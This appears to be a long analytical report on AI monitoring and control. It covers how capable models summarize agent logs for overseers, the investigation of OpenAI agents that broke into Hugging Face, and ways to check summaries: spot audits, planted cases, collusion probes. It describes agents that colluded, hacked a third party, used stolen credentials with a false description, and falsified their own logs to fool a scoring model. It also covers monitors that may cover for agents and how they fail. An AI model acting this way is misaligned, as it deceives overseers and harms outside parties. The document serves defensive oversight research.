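A summarizer from another developer may offer some protection against coordination signals, but two major efforts to read agents' logs with AI in 2026 didn't use one. OpenAI monitors its coding agents with its own most capable models, and outside investigators used an OpenAI model to study the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Neither effort included a controlled comparison with a weaker trusted model, but the outside investigators were unusually frank about what their capable untrusted model got wrong.

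### OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. GPT-5.4 Thinking monitored 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the rest came mainly from custom or local setups that OpenAI was still working to include. The monitor received everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and raw chain of thought. The more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. An outside company couldn't do the same with a hosted OpenAI model, because customers get at most a summary of the chain of thought.

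The monitor flagged everything that employees had independently reported, as well as other cases. It caught agents working around restrictions to finish a task, but OpenAI had not detected any real sabotage or scheming. One reader objected that matching employees' reports is a low bar. Those reports can't reveal anything that both the employees and the monitor missed.

Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, replied that a model would first have to work out how to evade the monitor. He expected the monitor to catch it planning this, because OpenAI's models seemed very monitorable and unable to control their chains of thought. He added that testing the monitor against models trained to obscure their reasoning was a high priority. His argument has weakened since March, because OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at controlling what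 it writes.

Readers disagreed about one flagged case, in which an agent had received the same automated question, asking for the time, hundreds of times. The agent began to reply with instructions apparently meant to manipulate whatever was sending the question. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, while one reader thought the model was acting out anger and wanted the questions to stop. If a summarizer called the agent "confused" or "hostile", an overseer who never opened the log would probably accept that interpretation.

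### A model that monitors itself

Another reader raised a more basic objection. If OpenAI uses its latest model to monitor copies of that same model, and the model starts scheming, it may not report itself.

Williams agreed that collusion was a concern and that OpenAI needed to watch for it and measure it. On balance, he still thought it made sense to rely mainly on the most powerful models. OpenAI also checks every run several times with different monitors, including older models, and he wanted that to continue. One of his reasons was that the main misalignment OpenAI sees is an obsession with completing the task, or with seeming to complete it.

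The older monitors protect against collusion only if reviewers investigate their alarms even when the newest model disagrees. The same applies when a weak summarizer is paired with a capable one.

Williams's reasoning gives stronger grounds for trusting a monitor not to collude than for trusting its accuracy. A monitor whose only goal is to do its task of reporting misconduct has no motive to protect an agent. But a monitor whose goal is to seem to complete its task might return a plausible verdict on a log it hasn't understood.

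The Hugging Face incident later weakened even the first half of this argument. Many of the agents helped one another even when this didn't help with their own tasks, and some gave up their own chance of success to do so. Most ran on an internal research model, so this is only indirect evidence about the models OpenAI uses as monitors.

Somebody in the same discussion pointed out that OpenAI's "mini" models are distilled from its large ones, meaning that they learn by imitating them, and might pick up the large models' faults. A much older model such as GPT-4 avoids that problem but costs more per token than recent ones. A distilled model may still be unable to deceive well, but the overseer has less reason to assume that its tendencies differ from those of the agent whose logs it summarizes.

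### Changes since March

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access. It explains that each step can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. A monitor of whole runs has to connect distant steps, so this change probably increases the advantage of a capable monitor over a weaker one.

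A week earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. Its chain-of-thought monitoring covered 99.9% of coding traffic but wasn't running on these agents, which were in a different part of the company.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe, and that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but the decisive log entries are easier to recognise in hindsight.

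An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the attack peaked, and that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors the chains of thought, tool use and actions of agents in training much more closely. Its planned alert system is supposed to notify people within 30 minutes of a severe incident, and employees who can't respond quickly enough are expected to pause the activity. This rule reduces the harm a poor summary can do, because nobody has to understand the log before stopping the agent.

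### Reading 1,300 logs in six days

OpenAI also invited outsiders to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found during six days at OpenAI's offices between 30 July and 16 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models.

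The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness. Some tasks had accidentally been made impossible, and the agents assigned them started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most seem to have hoped to learn how the test would score them.

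The investigators had a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 logs with raw chains of thought. Many of the logs were millions of tokens long. If the average was three million, one person working full time would need almost a century to read them all at an ordinary speed. OpenAI eventually allowed the investigators 400 million tokens a minute, a rate at which models could process the same text in about ten minutes.

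Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in credits. Roughly 5% of the agents in the attack had also run Sol, and nearly all the others ran what OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, so the investigators couldn't run it. They could read what it had written, but they couldn't test whether it would behave differently if one detail of the situation changed.

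Sol did much of the reading in two stages. The investigators chose twelve topics, such as attempts to deceive people or to warn them. For each topic, Sol read every log in portions, listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another Sol agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, went back to some of the logs, and wrote up its conclusions with the best examples. This is hierarchical summarization, much like Anthropic's system for finding misuse.

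The Sol agents' condensed analysis was still too long, at well over a thousand pages. The investigators found much of it hard to understand, and it often failed to highlight the most important findings. On some topics, including the agents' large joint projects, the investigators didn't have time to read much of it. They tried to check the analysis by hand, but individual messages and bits of reasoning made little sense without a lot of context, so they had to defer substantially to Sol.

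Sol's safety filters also hindered the investigators at first. OpenAI had to give them access to Sol without the classifiers that block requests related to hacking, and they describe this access as crucial for their work. An ordinary customer who wants a summary of a real break-in might find that the filters block the most important entries.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong

Some errors look like carelessness. A Sol agent preparing an early draft of a figure missed a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't realise this for some time. Another agent reported several nonexistent differences between two sets of logs. Deliberate concealment is an unlikely explanation for that error, because inventing those differences wouldn't protect anyone. A third agent searched the logs for anything interesting and returned some good examples of conflict between agents, along with many claims that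 didn't hold up when checked.

Sol searched for agents that had considered warning a human and returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. Its omissions were harder to discover. An early search for deception missed that some agents had falsified entries in their own logs, and the investigators learned of this only on their second-to-last day at OpenAI.

They then had Sol search specifically for tampering. Wijk and colleagues report that this search led to 96 logs with clear evidence of falsified entries but missed several others, including the log of the agent that had founded the message board. They think this was mainly because the falsification was often complex and happened in background processes that Sol struggled to follow, though gaps in the logs may also have contributed. A weaker model would probably have missed more. Since even a leading model missed some of the falsification,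 the 95% catch rate assumed earlier for an honest, capable summarizer may be too high for the hardest cases.

How a search was defined could also considerably change the percentage an overseer saw. Sol found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their logs, but the investigators think it interpreted the question narrowly. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of interfering with the scoring.

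Sol also understated a deceptive act. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, under a false, innocent-looking description. Sol didn't clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive, and Wijk and colleagues considered its account substantially misleading.

They asked another Sol agent to review the case. It suggested that the first account may have overstated how worrying the behaviour was, because other agents on the message board had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the repository's owner might have too. But the other agents had no authority to approve anything, so the second account was further from the truth than the first. An overseer who saw only that two reviews had found little to worry about might still have felt reassured. This illustrates why running the same summarizer twice is a poor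 use of money.

Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose log it was reading. The experiments on 264-word documents couldn't test for this. Unlike those documents, the logs contained long stretches of an agent's reasoning about why its next step made sense. The investigators worry that Sol's choice of examples and its summaries made the agents' reasoning and deception look more innocent than they were.

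They also worry that Sol may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. If so, bias seems a better explanation than an attempt to protect the agents, since a summarizer covering for them would be unlikely to make their break-in look more organised.

A charitable reading can also be right. In another case, an agent chose an approach because it would look less suspicious, and Sol argued that the agent was worried about an automated filter rather than a person. The investigators listed the case as possible deception and included Sol's objection, so readers can weigh both.

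The people made mistakes too. For the first two visits, they thought a recurring word on the message board referred to a phase of a joint project, and they learned on the third that it was an agent's name. But they believe a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. Changing the prompts helped only somewhat.

### Could Sol have been lying?

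Wijk and colleagues noticed no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, but they couldn't rule out that it had lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture. They write that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". They also say that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without AI.

They were concerned because Sol had cooperated extensively with other agents during the incident in activity it knew was unwanted. They also thought that reading the logs might have made collusion with other agents more salient to Sol.

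If investigators are unlikely to notice a lie, not noticing one is weak evidence that the model was honest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the investigation there was a 10% chance that Sol would deliberately mislead the investigators at some point, and a 30% chance that they would notice if it did. If they notice nothing, the chance that it misled them falls only to about 7%.

The data may still contain some evidence about bias, if not about lying. Sol agents produced 122 of the 1,196 logs in the last batch OpenAI supplied. If Sol described misconduct in those logs more mildly than similar misconduct by the internal model, it would seem to favour other Sol agents. If it was equally mild about both, it would more likely be adopting the viewpoint of whichever agent's log it reads. Neither result would show whether it was doing so on purpose.

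The investigators didn't test a weaker trusted model on these logs. The only other model they name in their analysis is GPT-5.6 Terra, which sorted messages by topic. Their experience therefore doesn't show how much evidence a weaker summarizer would have kept, or whether it would have resisted the agents' point of view any better. The investigators, three experienced researchers with generous access, couldn't tell an honest but unreliable summarizer from one that was occasionally lying.

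### How much depended on Sol

Some of the report's conclusions depend much more heavily on Sol's judgment than others:

| Conclusion | How the investigators reached it | What an error by Sol could do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents sent over 70,000 messages and files | Text-matching rules, mostly implemented by AI agents | Change the count, but people can inspect and rerun the rules |
| Agents in the dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages | A search for the origin of 100 random messages | Produce a false match, which people can see by comparing the message with the log |
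| About 700 agents joined the attack | A search of every log | Change the count, but people can check a sample |
| Most attackers wanted information about the scoring | Sorting the stated reasons of 100 agents | Change the story, because nobody inspected the results carefully |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | A search of every log, which Sol then wrote up | Hide the exceptions |

The search for the origin of messages is a good example of work that an untrusted model can do fairly safely. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search every log for the action that had written each one. Wijk and colleagues report that it found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more it found the agent but not the action, mostly because part of the log was missing, and for one it found no author. (The report's itemised results add up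 to 101, so one of these counts must be slightly off.)

With one failure in 100, the dataset could plausibly contain as little as 95% of the agents' messages, so "well over 95%" is a little more confident than this sample alone justifies. The check also measured only whether the logs were present, and summaries of a nearly complete dataset can still be misleading.

An earlier round of the same check changed the investigation. The investigators then had about 285 logs, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Of 100 random messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their logs. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six. After repeating the test on a larger sample, OpenAI estimated that the logs contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

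OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 logs, some of which the investigators already had. Until then, even a perfect summary of the available logs would have left out most of the attack. The investigators discovered that logs were missing only because they could compare the ones they had with a separate record, the message board.

They had a similar advantage in timing events. The logs didn't show when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times from clues in the text and asked OpenAI for the correct times of 20 actions. Times found directly in the logs were right to within seconds, and times estimated from neighbouring entries to within a few minutes. In a larger test, the median error was about 12 seconds, although the worst was about nine hours.

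No such answer key existed for the agents' motives or their attempts to deceive people. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that their own monitoring for severe deception had found nothing notable so far, but that work was unfinished.

Greenblatt (2026) also published a five-minute summary of the report under the same title. It repeats that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and mentions a search for such cases, but doesn't mention that Sol did the searching. He may well have left this out for length, and he links to the full report. But the omission shows that an honest human expert can also leave out a decisive detail, since someone who reads only the summary can't tell that the finding depends on a model whose honesty the investigators couldn't establish.

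Other readers have little raw material to check the story against. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from chains of thought, but OpenAI let them publish only 30 word for word, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI's own report offers less, and a critic complains in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that it contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or OpenAI's employees.

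### When the log itself is false

The investigators found falsified entries in about 7% of the logs. These entries showed an agent running a command or receiving a result when something else had happened. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they couldn't rule it out. They expect the true share to be somewhat above 7% because Sol missed some cases.

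No summarizer can correct a falsified log entry. Suppose the tests in the refund case still fail, but the agent has falsified entry 133 to show that all 64 pass. An honest expert who reads the log may well report that the tests pass. If the falsification removes the decisive evidence, the catch rates *w* and *c* both fall to zero for that case, and the choice of summarizer no longer matters. The company would have to rerun the tests or check a record that the agent couldn't change.

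A summarizer may still be able to warn the overseer that certain log entries are unreliable, even though it can't recover what they should have contained. The agents don't seem to have altered their chains of thought, and preparing the falsification required steps that were visible in their logs. Sol sometimes missed these signs, so a weaker model would probably be worse at giving such warnings.

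Most of the logs also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board during the main week. They found no case in which an agent had successfully changed earlier entries in these logs, but again couldn't rule it out. Agents also gained further access to OpenAI's systems after 13 July, when the period under investigation ended.

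The agents falsified entries because they wrongly believed that a model would read their logs to check whether they had followed the rules of the test, and they wanted that model to see a legitimate success. They seldom showed interest in fooling people. An agent may therefore try to mislead a summarizer just to get a better score, without any wider plan against its operators, and it could succeed even if the summarizer is honest.

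## How can a summary be checked without trusting its writer?

An overseer doesn't need to know whether a summarizer like Sol is honest if some check would catch a bad summary in either case. Useful checks exist for most of the ways a summary can fail, but none covers every failure, and few have been tried on a model that has a reason to conceal something.

### Citations expose invention

Anthropic's reports on computer use cite the interactions behind their conclusions, and an overseer can demand a citation for every statement in a summary. Such citations expose invented events but do little about omission. A summary of the refund log might read:

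> The agent traced the failure to refunds in yen (entry 38). All 64 tests now pass (entry 133).

Both citations are correct, and neither leads the overseer to the cheat in entry 132.

Even an honest summarizer has to find the right entries and understand them. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, measured how well models do both. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 software examples each:

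| Part | Material | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Programs whose task documents lack 484 requirements that the researchers deleted | Behaviour in the code that the document no longer mentions |
| SilentSwap | Programs with five changes each that contradict the document but pass all existing tests | The five changes |
| FeedbackTrace | Real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something | The decision the user objected to |

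SilentSwap is closest to the refund case, because the tests pass while the program does the wrong thing. FeedbackTrace is closest to summarizing a log.

The researchers compared monitors that read the raw material with monitors that used their Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG). An ordinary program builds the graph by cutting a log into numbered pieces, such as a tool call with its result or a paragraph of the agent's reply. It groups the pieces that belong to the same request, so that the monitor can see what the user asked for and what the agent did and reported. It then arranges the groups by task and links tasks that refer to each other. The monitor reads the graph, describes the decision that most needs the user's attention, and cites one or two pieces as evidence.

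A program builds the graph using fixed rules, without a language model. It can lose information, but it can't omit an entry to protect the agent.

In the FeedbackTrace results, the evidence score is the share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence. For the decision score, two AI judges rated from 0 to 1 how well the monitor's description matched the reference answer.

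| Monitor | Evidence, raw log | Evidence, EBG | Decision, raw log | Decision, EBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.460 | 0.485 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.513 | 0.508 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.480 | 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.378 | 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.415 | 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.258 | 0.280 |
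| Kimi K3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.420 | 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.443 | 0.518 |

EBG helped every monitor find evidence, but even the best ones cited none of the right evidence in 39% of sessions. With EBG, Terra found more evidence, but its score for describing the decision fell by 0.005. Sun and colleagues conclude that better retrieval can go with weaker interpretation. Terra's drop is too small to show this by itself, but the results on SilentSwap are more convincing. There, EBG raised Sol's score for locating the changed code from 0.46 to 0.67, while Sol's score for explaining the change stayed at 0.60.

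Sun and colleagues also examined the failures of three of the monitors when using EBG. Under one judge's scoring, the monitor already had the relevant evidence in 74–81% of the failures on SpecGAP and 69–77% of those on SilentSwap, where they examined only failures to locate a change. On FeedbackTrace, it had the evidence every time. An overseer therefore can't solve the problem just by giving the summarizer more of the log. These results don't show whether the monitors misunderstood the evidence or overlooked it. A FeedbackTrace monitor, for example, receives the whole session at once and may have missed the relevant passage.

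Longer sessions lowered the evidence scores. For three of the monitors, the average score on raw logs was 0.67 for the shortest third of sessions and 0.42 for the longest third. EBG raised the average by 0.11 in the longest third, where a typical session had about 86,000 tokens. The logs from the Hugging Face attack were often dozens of times longer than that.

Organising the evidence also gave weaker models only limited help. With EBG, Luna described decisions in the coding sessions about as well as Sol did from raw logs. But on SilentSwap, Luna still explained changes far less well than Sol, scoring 0.29 against 0.60.

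In a separate test, half the examples contained nothing the user needed to know. On FeedbackTrace, Luna with EBG flagged 94% of the sessions that deserved attention and 84% of those that didn't, which is barely better than flagging everything. GLM-5.3 was more selective, flagging 54% of the sessions that deserved attention and 16% of those that didn't.

The researchers then added an EBG-based review to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and gave it five research tasks based on documented problems. In one, which was much like the bakery's forecast, Codex could add 80 training examples, eight of which came from altered copies of the test data. Without the review, it used them and reported a gain of 3.3 percentage points. With the review, it traced where the examples came from, told the user and kept the original model. Codex did each task only once with the review and once without, and the review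 included checklists of what to look for, so these cases show that the method can work but not how often.

None of these monitors had a reason to hide anything, so their scores are evidence about *w* and *c*, the rates at which weak models and honest capable models keep the decisive evidence, but not about *s*, the rate of concealment.

### Reading a random sample in full

People can catch omissions by reading some logs in full and comparing them with the summaries. This works whether the summarizer misunderstood the evidence, was biased or was colluding, because the reader doesn't rely on the summarizer to point anything out.

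Suppose people read a random 2% of logs, and the summarizer has left misconduct out of its summaries of 100 logs. Each of those logs has a 98% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that people find at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

If only one log contains hidden misconduct, the chance is 2%. Reading more logs helps, but never enough to make a single act safe to rely on finding:

| Logs with hidden misconduct | People read 2% | People read 10% |
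|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% |
| 100 | 87% | over 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that the overseer picks logs independently and at random, and that neither the agent nor the summarizer can predict which ones. It also assumes that the logs are genuine, so it fails if an agent has falsified the decisive entries. Finally, it assumes that the reader always recognises misconduct in a log they read. If a reader notices subtle sabotage only 60% of the time, the chance of catching it in any one affected log falls to 1.2%, and the chance of finding at least one of the 100 drops from 87% to 70%.

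Even a 2% sample can take a long time to read. If one person would need almost a century to read all the logs from the Hugging Face attack, reading 2% of them would take almost two years. Spot checks are much more practical for short runs, or for long runs if the readers have software that helps them search.

An overseer can be more likely to catch rare but severe acts by reading more of the logs where such acts are possible. The web shop might read 2% of all logs, plus every log in which an agent could change where refunds go. A fixed rule based on what the agent can access should select these logs, because a dishonest summarizer could otherwise steer people away from them.

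Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits alongside audits that follow an alarm, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. Random audits also give the overseer information about the logs that triggered no alarm, where any successful concealment would be.

### Planting known misconduct

Most logs in a random sample will contain no misconduct, so a reviewer may learn little from the sample about how the summarizer treats it. Planted test cases solve this problem because each one contains something to report.

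Suppose the summarizer reports the misconduct in all 300 of 300 planted cases. If its true miss rate is *m*, it would get a perfect score with probability (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰. The largest miss rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *m*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If the summarizer misses none of 300 cases, its miss rate is below about 1%, a limit approximated by dividing three by the number of cases. If it misses one, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

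The test cases have to be independent and resemble the misconduct the overseer is worried about. Three hundred versions of the refund cheat would show that the summarizer can recognise that cheat, but they would be little evidence that it can recognise a forecast trained on the wrong month.

The summarizer must also be unable to tell planted cases from real ones. If it recognises nine in ten of 300 planted cases as tests and behaves well on those, only the other 30 are evidence of how it behaves in real use. A perfect score on 30 cases puts the miss rate below about 9.5%, and the overseer can't tell that the sample has shrunk. If the summarizer recognises all of them, the test shows only that it can report misconduct. Planted cases are good for finding inability and bias, but they are much weaker evidence against collusion.

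Logs from real incidents probably make the best planted cases. Whenever a spot check finds misconduct, the developer can change the names and details and add the log to the test set. This log will look more natural than one written for a test, although it can't contain a signal that agents have started using since then.

### Giving the two models different jobs

An overseer with a trusted model and a capable one can have both summarize every log, but can also divide the work between them:

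1. The trusted model picks out the passages that need explaining, such as every change to a test, a permission or a data file.
2. The capable model reads the whole log, explains each of those passages and adds any others that it thinks matter.
3. The trusted model opens every cited entry and checks that it contains what the explanation claims.
4. If the trusted model finds a citation wrong, or still thinks a passage is suspicious, a person reads that part of the log.

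In the refund log, the trusted model might pick entry 132 just because it changes the file under test, without understanding the change. The capable model can then no longer protect the agent by leaving the entry out. It has to report the cheat or write a false explanation, which anybody can check against the code.

It works less well for the bakery. Entry 23 copies a file, as many harmless entries do, so a trusted model may well pass over it. Only an honest capable model would add the entry. The trusted model may also accept a false explanation of something it can't follow. As with two summaries, the protection disappears if people decide not to open the log because of the capable model's explanations.

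The checker needs strict rules about what counts as support, and the rules Sun and colleagues gave their AI judges would suit it well. Evidence is direct only if the cited entries confirm a fact on their own and don't contradict the claim on an important point, such as whether the agent planned an action or carried it out. In one of their Codex cases, the agent reported that it had successfully checked a live connection, when the software had only returned a stored response. A checker that looked for the word "passed" would have approved the claim.

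No known published experiment tests this arrangement with a trusted model and an untrusted one. However, *AgentHorizon* (2026), a study of AI judges for long computer tasks, supports treating selection and explanation as separate jobs. It finds that a judge must both pick the relevant evidence and work out what it implies for the user's request. Letting judges go back to earlier screenshots and actions was not enough. A judge may confirm that the requested output exists but overlook the one action that makes the run unacceptable.

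*SeekJudge* (2026) shows that the division is technically workable. One copy of a model condenses each step of a run into a few lines. Another copy reads the resulting timeline, chooses a screenshot and writes a question about it, and a third answers. They can repeat this up to eight times before the verdict. The system's largest input is a sixth to a quarter the size of what existing judges need. The design saves computation, but it doesn't protect against dishonesty, because all the copies are the same model. For that protection, an overseer would have to put different models in the roles, and the trusted model would need to choose what to examine from the raw log, not from a timeline that the capable one had condensed.

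### Hiding who wrote the log

If a summarizer favours logs that it recognises as its own, the overseer can try to make them harder to recognise. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with five models that answered multiple-choice questions about long texts and explained their choices. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's. The researchers kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right, and showed each pair to the judge in both orders to exclude judgments that depended on position.

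The three larger models were better judges overall, but they were more likely to favour their own answer when it was wrong. DeepSeek-V3, for example, rated its own answer the better one in 73% of its comparisons, although it was better in 66%. Judges were also more likely to favour a wrong answer if they recognised it as their own.

When the researchers replaced just two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms, judges recognised their answers less often and favoured their wrong answers less. The edits hardly affected judges that had written neither answer, and people who compared 500 examples found the two versions equally good. Changing the style of code without changing what it did also made judges more accurate.

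Mahbub and Feng then had each judge rewrite the other model's answer in the judge's own style. The bias grew, although it should have disappeared if it came only from style, and the judges became better at picking out their own answers. With no difference in style to go on, they apparently chose the answer they agreed with.

An overseer can reword an agent's log to hide the agent's style from the summarizer, but the agent's opinions will still come through. If the agent considers its workaround legitimate and the summarizer is a copy with the same view, the summarizer may accept the workaround however it is worded. Rewording would also do little about a summarizer's general reluctance to get other agents shut down.

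There may also be less self-preference to remove than researchers thought. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects how the bias is estimated. On a set of mathematics problems, the correction lowers the estimate from 46.6% to 18.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 29.4% to 4.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. The remaining 4.4% could be due to chance.

Logs are riskier to reword than answers to a quiz. Replacing a word in a command with a synonym can change what the command does, and a dishonest or careless rewriter could remove the evidence before the summarizer sees it. It seems safer to remove model names automatically, reword only the agent's prose, and leave every tool call and result unchanged. The person who opens the log should see the original.

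Rewording may be more useful as a test than as a permanent safeguard. Idowu and colleagues suggest that auditors replay interactions with the communication altered or partly removed, to see whether the coordination continues. An overseer could similarly have the same model summarize a log before and after rewording. If entry 132 repeatedly appears in summaries of the reworded log but not in summaries of the original, something in the original wording probably influenced the model. The test would miss a signal in the agent's actions rather than its wording.

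### Looking inside the summarizer

A model that leaves something out of a summary may still have processed it internally. A probe is a small program that looks for signs of this in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading and writing. Developers have reported probes that identify colluding agents almost perfectly, but *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) shows that these results are misleading.

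In earlier tests, every colluding agent had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent decided to do. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the instruction and refused it. In 2,500 simulated committee discussions, groups of three to eight agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. Some agents were secretly told to push the group towards the worse option.

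The researchers measured how often a detector gives a random colluder a higher score than a random refuser, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On this measure, a published type of probe scored 0.46. Their reconstruction of another published detector flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. They then trained a probe using refusers as examples of innocent agents, and it scored 1.00. When they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model processed, that score fell to 0.61. In repeats with a different task and two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80.

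Timing had also inflated earlier results. A simple rule that looked for votes for the colluders' option found nothing before the vote, but scored 0.99 after the vote at finding successful collusion.

These probes mostly detect such an instruction in the summarizer's input, and there would be none if the summarizer covered for an agent on its own initiative. Two of the experiments come closer to that situation.

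In one experiment, all the special agents received the same instruction and could choose whether to collude. Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe to tell the agents that colluded from those that refused, so it couldn't succeed by detecting the instruction. It still scored 0.73 after they removed the instruction, which suggests that the agents' activations reflect the decision. The probe was a weak alarm, catching 45% of attempts when they allowed false alarms in 1% of innocent discussions. If summaries gave similar results, and ten of 10,000 were collusive, the overseer would have to look into about 100 false alarms to find four or five real cases.

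In the other, the researchers trained the goal into the agents' weights, so no text mentioned it. The better probe scored 0.995 at telling these agents from ones trained on honest replies. But at the alarm threshold set earlier, it also flagged 21% of the discussions with honestly trained agents. The probe trained on decisions flagged none of those, but caught only 14% of the discussions with the hidden goal. The agents had learned from colluders' replies, so the probes may have detected traces of that training rather than the goal itself.

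Probes are still worth studying because text sometimes contains no evidence. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the bad option in public before the vote. Even a program given every public position in every round detected only 5% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate. Similarly, the text of a summary that leaves out entry 132 may contain no evidence of the omission.

For now, few overseers could use a probe, because it needs access to the summarizer's activations, which companies don't get when they rent a model through an API. The experiments also tested only fairly small open models, none of them acting as summarizers. When Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to released examples in which agents had started colluding without being instructed to, it did no better than chance.

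### Borrowing from the fight against cartels

Governments and companies have long had to deal with inspectors who protect the people they inspect. Idowu and colleagues list the measures these institutions use and propose equivalents for AI, but mostly don't test those equivalents.

Rotation is meant for regulators who come to share the views of people in an industry after working with them for years. Sol similarly adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose logs it read, but it did so within a single log. Giving the next log to another model wouldn't prevent that, and switching models halfway through a log would make distant entries harder to connect.

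Rotating summarizers is more promising against collusion, because an agent that can't predict which model will read its log can't tailor a signal to it. If the overseer assigns logs at random among four summarizers and one conceals all misconduct, it affects only about a quarter of the logs. It would also report noticeably less misconduct than the others, as long as there is enough misconduct to compare and the others don't conceal it too.

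**Independent audit** means the people who benefit from a good report don't control the inspection. Idowu and colleagues propose that the team that trains agents to perform well shouldn't set the thresholds for detecting collusion, and that outsiders should review the system periodically. For summaries, someone other than the agent's developers should choose the random logs and write the planted cases. This helps against careless or self-serving people as well as dishonest models, but outside auditors who use the same summarizer will miss whatever it leaves out.

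**Rewards for reporting** have broken up cartels. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission. Idowu and colleagues suggest similarly rewarding AI agents with a higher score when they report another agent's misconduct and an overseer confirms it. Confirmation is often hard because an AI informant may offer only an opaque or probabilistic claim. A summarizer can make it easier by citing a log entry. But a developer who rewards only confirmed reports may teach the summarizer to report obvious misconduct and leave out whatever an overseer would struggle to confirm.

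Rewards for reporting collusion might also lead agents to file false reports against each other, or to take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. Heavy penalties for collusion could make agents give up legitimate cooperation as well.

All these measures face other difficulties. Two models with similar training may leave out the same entry without coordinating, so an auditor can't infer collusion from matching omissions. An agent may have learned a collusive habit without anything like knowledge of it, and so have nothing to confess. Agents that learn which patterns lead to penalties may avoid those patterns and keep colluding. Even when auditors establish that models colluded, they may not be able to tell which model or which part of its training caused it.

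Developers can also easily copy or alter a model, so they could redeploy a penalised model with slightly different weights and a clean record. Idowu and colleagues consider it an open question when an altered model counts as a new one. The question also matters for models with good records. If the provider updates a summarizer that reported all 300 planted cases, the overseer can't assume that the new version would also report them all, and may have to run the test again.
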